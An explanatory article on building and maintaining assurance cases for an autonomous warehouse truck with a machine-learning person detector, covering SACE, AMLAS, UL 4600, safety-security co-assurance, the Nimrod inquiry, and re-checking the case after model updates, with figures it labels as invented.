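After testing, the integrator has hundreds of results and perhaps a few unrepaired weaknesses, and someone must still decide whether the truck may drive among people. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can check them. ISO 26262 requires one for the functional safety of road vehicles, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025). The FDA asks makers of infusion pumps to submit one, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

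### Claims, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, and the argument is the rule that leads from those facts to the claim. Engineers often diagram these in Goal Structuring Notation, which has symbols for claims, reasoning steps, evidence, context and assumptions.

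A short case for the truck might contain the following claims. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Top claim.** On a dry floor in this warehouse, at up to 3 metres per second, the truck fails to stop for a person standing in its lane in at most 1 in 100,000 approaches, and no feasible attack prevents it from stopping | The four claims below |
| **Person detector.** It fails to list the person before the truck is 4.1 metres away in at most 1% of approaches | Tests by the supplier and integrator |
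| **Monitor.** With an empty list, the scanner and brake controller fail to stop the truck in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches | Braking tests with the camera model disconnected |
| **Joint failure.** When the detector has missed someone, the monitor fails in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches | Dependent failure analysis; tests of the monitor on people the detector missed |
| **Attacks.** No feasible attack defeats both the detector and the monitor | Threat analysis, update tests and attempts to cause a collision |

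Multiplying the figures for the detector and joint failure gives 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. If the detector and monitor failed independently, the result would be 1 in a million, so the case allows for some dependence.

To support the joint failure claim with 95% confidence, the team needs about 3,000 scenes in which the detector missed someone and the monitor stopped the truck every time. Collecting that many misses would take about 300,000 ordinary approaches, so the team would have to stage the misses, for example with dummies in clothes that the detector tends to overlook.

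The claim about attacks needs a definition of "feasible" rather than a failure rate, because nobody knows how often someone will attack. The team might count as feasible every published attack and any other that its threat analysis rates above "very low".

A case may contain claims without evidence while the truck is still in development. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, allows this and describes such a case as valid but not yet sound. Its conclusion follows from its claims, but nobody has shown that the claims are true.

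### SACE for the whole truck

Two methods from the University of York help build such a case, one for an autonomous system and one for the trained models inside it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which adds eight stages to an ordinary safety process. Each stage produces part of the argument.

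| SACE stage | Work | Example in the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system may do by itself, and where | Dry aisles with at least 150 lux of light |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Combine a situation with a decision the system could make | A worker is hidden behind a rack and the truck speeds up |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify safe behaviour | Pass rack ends slowly |
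| 4. Safety requirements | Break requirements down for each level of the design | List a person by 4.1 metres |
| 5. Design | Justify the structure, including backups and monitors | A scanner that can stop the truck by itself |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Find failures that the chosen design introduces | Low sun blinds the camera |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Recognise the boundary and reduce the risk beyond it | Slow down when the lights fail |
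| 8. Verification | Show that the system meets its requirements | Drive towards dummies with an empty list |

Stage 7 is easy to underestimate because a machine can't always tell when its permitted conditions have ended. One example in the guidance is a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and can't tell when sleet has become snow. Another is a car that uses the rapid setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of heavy rain.

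The truck could measure the light in the aisle, but if it changed speed at a single threshold of 150 lux, readings near that value would make it switch back and forth. It might instead slow down at 200 lux and speed up again only at 250. This margin also helps if an attacker dims the lights, provided they can't also falsify the light sensor.

SACE's top claim covers the system's entire operational life, but its guidance covers only work done before the system enters service. The guidance also addresses one autonomous system at a time, so the integrator needs a further argument for a fleet of trucks that share aisles and updates.

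### AMLAS for the person detector

SACE does not cover the development of individual components. When a team using SACE allocates a safety requirement to a component that uses machine learning, it can continue with AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, and its inputs are the safety requirement and descriptions of the surroundings, the truck and the detector.

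| AMLAS stage | Work | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Record the allocated requirement and its context | List a person by 4.1 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Translate it into something model developers can measure | Find people at least a stated number of pixels tall |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the images | Include enough people in dark coats |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and record the reasons for each choice | Weigh missed people against false detections |
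| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on images its developers have not used | Combine low light with partly hidden people |
| 6. Deployment | Check assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, then test again | Run the model on the truck's own computer |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for the stop-sign detector described earlier. Stage 3 checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. But the verification data in Stage 5 should contain more difficult cases than normal use does, so the share of people missed in that set doesn't measure the detector's miss rate in normal use. A detector that misses 3% of the difficult cases may still meet the 1% limit in the warehouse. To support a claim that it does, the truck's team needs a second set of images that reflects ordinary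 approaches.

Stage 6 matters because developers often change a model to fit the computer it will run on. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so the team reruns the verification tests on that computer.

The AMLAS top claim, that the component meets its allocated safety requirements in the stated surroundings, then becomes a supporting claim in the system's case. AMLAS assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, so the system's case must justify them. If the truck's team allocates the requirement "list a person by 3 metres", the truck will stop too late even if the detector's case is sound.

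The requirement also depends on the rest of the design. Hawkins and colleagues allow the team to demand less of the trained model when a component without machine learning backs it up. In the truck, a change to the scanner can therefore invalidate the detector's requirement even if the detector stays the same.

Developers have completed AMLAS cases for real software. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, and the process requires 34 pieces of evidence. Paterson and colleagues also mention a model that recommends doses for patients with sepsis and a wildfire alert system. These projects show that teams can carry out the method, but not that it prevents accidents. AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled data before use. How to set precise safety metrics and how to justify the data are still open questions.

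### Modular cases and UL 4600

A detector's case that forms part of a truck's case is an example of a modular case. Each component of such a system usually has its own safety arguments, as *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) notes, and different companies may own them. The truck's case then relies on the detector's contract without repeating the supplier's evidence. It uses the promised miss rate as a claim and must show that every condition in the contract holds in this warehouse.

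A modular argument is most useful when a component changes. If the supplier retrains the detector and can still support the same guarantee under the same conditions, the integrator doesn't have to revise the planner's argument. But dividing the argument into modules can hide shared dependencies. For example, the cases for the detector and the positioning model may both rely on a clean camera lens. If each case only lists this as an assumption, neither shows that one dirty lens would undermine both. The top-level case therefore needs its own argument about shared causes of failure.

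UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly for vehicles without a human driver. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including the maintenance, data and outside services that safety depends on. As under ISO 26262, a supplier can have a component assessed out of context. The product's safety case must then show that the supplier's assumptions hold. If the safety case relies on redundancy, it must also address failures that the redundant parts could share.

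UL 4600 lists topics that a case must consider but sets no failure rates or pass marks. This suits a field where designs differ widely, but two manufacturers could conform to it with very different levels of risk. The standard requires a security plan but leaves most of the plan's content to other standards, so the truck's team would need more than UL 4600 to support the claim about attacks.

### One case or two linked cases

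Safety engineers know how to support most of the claims about the truck, but the claim about attacks needs security specialists. The integrator has to decide whether the two groups write one case together or two linked cases.

A single case covering both safety and security lets everyone see conflicts between them early. If authentication delays braking, for example, the same document contains the time limit and the reason for the check. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), published by the UK government, warns that unmanaged tensions between the two disciplines can introduce further safety and security failures.

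Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, accept that the disciplines can't work in isolation but doubt that a single process is realistic. They point out that no unified method had been widely adopted, and give several practical reasons:

- Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams and can't attend every joint meeting.
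- Joint workshops assume that everyone present is competent to judge the question.
- Several major security patches may arrive in less time than it takes to repeat a joint analysis.
- A detailed safety argument can show an attacker where the system is weak.

Their alternative is independent co-assurance. Each team writes its own case, based on a common set of principles, and they exchange information at agreed points. The teams' records are linked, so a new entry for a vulnerability also affects the entries for any hazards it could cause. The framework includes a way to restrict what the teams share. For the truck, the exchanges might look like this.

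| When | From the safety team | From the security team |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hazard analysis | A draft of the system boundary | Outside systems through which someone could reach the truck |
| After the threat analysis | The harm that follows if each safeguard fails | Attacks that disable more than one safeguard |
| Before a release | Time limits for the brakes | Results of attack tests and a list of open weaknesses |
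| After a published attack | Restrictions that would keep people safe | The truck versions it affects |

The safety and security teams have to first exchange information early. According to a University of York page on the British code of practice PAS 11281, security concerns can change the system boundary, the list of systems that affect safety and the validity of design assumptions. A safety team that consults the security team only after drawing the boundary may leave out the update server.

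Johnson and Kelly's paper is a proposal and reports no trial. A later paper, *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020), applies the framework to IEC 61508 and to Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The paper assumes that engineers design the system with formal models, and leaves the exchange points for other projects to future work. Johnson's thesis on the framework also identifies organisational barriers, such as unclear responsibilities and inadequate processes for accepting risk. Guidance remains scarce, which is why SISWG, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on security-informed safety, published a guide to building a combined case with the framework in March 2025.

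Two linked cases seem better for a company with separate safety and security departments, while a firm with four engineers would gain little from the extra paperwork. With two cases, the claim that no attack defeats both safeguards is the easiest to overlook. The safety team may regard it as a security matter, and the security team may not know that the scanner backs up the camera model, so one named person should be responsible for the claim.

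### How an assurance case can mislead

The usual criticism of assurance cases is confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this alongside weak guidance, dependence on the regulatory culture and poor treatment of uncertainty.

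In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but more than 40% of the hazards in it were still "open" and about 30% were "unclassified". The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger, which was fuel leaking near a hot pipe. The inquiry also found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years.

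A team can also present evidence about chance failures as if it covered attacks. If the truck completed 300,000 approaches without a collision, that would be good evidence about ordinary misses, but no evidence about a forged update if nobody sent one during the trial. The stop-sign detector's robustness requirements likewise cover only natural conditions. The truck's case should mark each piece of evidence as covering ordinary conditions, deliberate attacks or both.

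The third problem is that true claims about components may not imply a true claim about the system. For example, the calculation in the short case above covers only approaches in which the detector misses someone and the monitor then fails. But the planner and the monitor use the same brakes, so if the brakes don't respond, the truck hits the person even when the detector has listed them. The monitor claim allows up to 1 failure in 10,000 approaches, and all of those could be brake failures. That would be ten times the rate in the top claim. The team needs a separate and much stricter claim about the brakes.

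Doubts about individual claims can also add up. If the team is 95% confident in each of the four supporting claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4 × 5% = 20%.

### Recorded doubts and independent review

One reply to these criticisms is to record reasons why the case might be wrong. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, calls such a reason a defeater. It can challenge a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Defeaters for the truck might include:

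- "One engineer approved all the test scenes." The team can answer this by having someone else select a new set.
- "The brakes serve both safeguards." This remains open until the missing claim has evidence.
- "Nobody has tried to blind the camera and scanner together." The team could accept this for a trial behind a fence, but not for work among people.

Each defeater needs someone responsible for it and a recorded result. If every doubt on the list is marked "answered" the day before release, that suggests the team wrote it to satisfy the reviewer. In 2011, Leveson went further and recommended that analysts reverse the goal and try to show that the system is unsafe. The truck's team could pay a separate group for every gap it finds.

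Independent reviewers can notice problems that the people who wrote the safety case have stopped seeing. SACE suggests that high-risk systems may need reviewers from a different organisation, and UL 4600 requires independent assessment. But an outside company was supposed to check the Nimrod safety case, and according to the inquiry, it supported the approval without having read the reports. To be useful, reviewers also need time, access to the evidence and the authority to delay the release.

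Quality checks on security cases have been even less common. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* reports that they were notably absent from the literature it reviewed.

There is little direct evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill collected evidence for and against seven claimed benefits from more than 50 publications and nearly a dozen interviews. This evidence can show what practitioners have experienced, but not how many accidents the cases prevented. A fair comparison would be hard because the industries that require assurance cases also have stricter regulators and more experienced engineers. The best reason to write an assurance case is that it helps a reviewer point to a specific flaw, such as the missing claim about the brakes.

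### Events that reopen the argument

An assurance case applies to one version of the truck in one operating environment, so the team should decide in advance which events will require a review of the case.

| Event | Example | Claims to reopen first |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The supplier adds images of new work jackets | Detector, joint failure and attacks |
| New supplier model | The integrator buys another company's detector | The same claims, plus every assumption in the new contract |
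| New sensor | A heat sensor helps the monitor to recognise people | Monitor, joint failure and attacks |
| Published attack | A printed pattern works against a similar detector | Attacks, although the truck hasn't changed |
| Drift | The warehouse replaces its lamps and packaging film | Detector and monitor |
| New use | The truck starts working in a hospital corridor | All of them |

Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on models that another company hosts and can update at any time. The owner then can't freeze the configuration that the case describes. The truck's detector runs on board, so its integrator can refuse an update, but a hospital whose dosing model runs on the supplier's server may not notice one. The hospital's contract should therefore guarantee a fixed version and notification of any replacement.

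Use can also reveal hazards that nobody had identified. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue on its map. After discovering this, the team returned to its hazard analysis. For the truck, the equivalent might be a detector that lists a person correctly but places them half a metre outside the lane.

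### Tracing one update through the truck's case

Suppose the supplier retrains the detector on images of the warehouse's new orange jackets. The supplier also stores the weights at lower precision, so the detector processes fifteen images a second instead of ten. In the supplier's tests, the miss rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. These figures and the results below are invented.

The old tests were run on the detector's old weights, so their results no longer support this claim. The integrator repeats the tests on the truck's computer and confirms the 0.5%. It also finds that the tracker's memory is set to five images rather than half a second. Five images now span only a third of a second, so the tracker drops a hidden person sooner.

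**Monitor.** The integrator compares checksums and confirms that the scanner's software and stopping zone are unchanged. But the detector now sends 50% more lists over the network that also carries the scanner's signal, so the team has to check that the brakes still respond within 0.33 seconds.

The old evidence on joint failure came from people whom the old detector missed. The new detector misses fewer people overall but more people in black clothing, which also reflects less of the scanner's light. So when the new detector misses someone, the monitor also fails in 1 in 250 approaches, up from 1 in 1,000 with the old detector.

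The worst printed attack pattern for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones, so the team searches again. The tracker's shorter memory makes it easier for a pattern to hide a person. The team also checks who supplied the new images, because someone could have tampered with them.

For the top claim, the joint failure rate is now 0.005 × 0.004 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000. That is twice the permitted rate, even though the detector misses half as many people as before.

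The integrator should reject this release, even though reviewers who looked only at the detector's miss rate would have approved it. The supplier could add images of people in black clothing, and the integrator should define the tracker's memory in seconds.

### Component inventories

To trace an update this way, the team needs to know what the truck contains and which claims rely on each part. For each model, an inventory should record the version and checksum of the weights, the data sets, any pretrained network, the software libraries, the hardware and the settings. It should also link each entry to the claims that depend on it, which an ordinary list of software components does not do.

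Suppose researchers publish an attack on a pretrained vision network. With a complete inventory, the integrator can search for that network and find that both the detector and the positioning model started from it. The integrator could then trace the problem to the claims about the detector, joint failure and attacks within minutes. If the inventory omits the network, the integrator has to ask each supplier, and one of them may not know what its model started from.

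The inventory must match the trucks. If a technician shortens the stopping zone on one truck so that it no longer halts beside a rack, the case no longer describes that truck. Each truck could report the checksums of its software and settings at the start of every shift, and stay parked if they differ from the approved list.

### Monitoring the claims in operation

Some evidence only becomes available once the system is in use. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for developing a system around an evolving assurance case, moves part of the assurance work from development to operation. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online from offline monitoring. Online monitoring compares the model's performance with its safety requirements while the machine runs, so that the machine can switch to a fallback. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes, such as a new shift pattern, that could make the requirements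 themselves unsuitable.

UL 4600 links measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold, and crossing it suggests that a particular claim may be false. The truck can't count its detector's misses directly, because a missed person produces no detection. But someone can find many of the misses by checking the stored images for a person whenever the scanner stops the truck and the detector's list is empty.

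At a miss rate of 1%, the team should expect about 10 misses in 1,000 approaches to people. If the misses are independent, 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so 20 would be a reasonable threshold for reopening the detector claim.

This indicator can't count a person whom both the detector and the scanner miss, unless someone reports a near miss or an injury. It also responds too slowly to attacks, because an attack that hides a person once adds only one miss to the count. For attacks, the team needs indicators that trigger an investigation after a single event, such as a rejected update, an unexplained change of settings or a printed pattern found in an aisle.

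### Releasing and rolling back an update

The integrator can limit the damage from a bad release by installing it on one truck first. But if that truck makes 2,000 approaches to people in a week, and the joint failure rate is 2 in 100,000 approaches, the chance of seeing a joint failure in a week-long trial is only about 4%. Such a short trial can reveal crashes, delays and frequent misses, but it can't replace the tests that support the joint failure claim.

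The truck accepts only versions with a higher number than the installed one, so that an attacker can't reinstall an outdated release with a known weakness. If a problem appears after an update, the supplier can safely restore the previous version by signing the old weights again under a new version number, after the same approval as any other release. The supplier and integrator should rehearse this process.

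BSI (2025) advises organisations to assess their earlier assurance case when they upgrade or maintain a system, and the same check makes sense when they roll back an upgrade. The old version may have a weakness that the new one repaired. The warehouse may also have issued the orange jackets in the meantime, so the old test results would no longer apply to the people in the aisles. If neither version has adequate evidence, the operator should keep the trucks away from people until one does.
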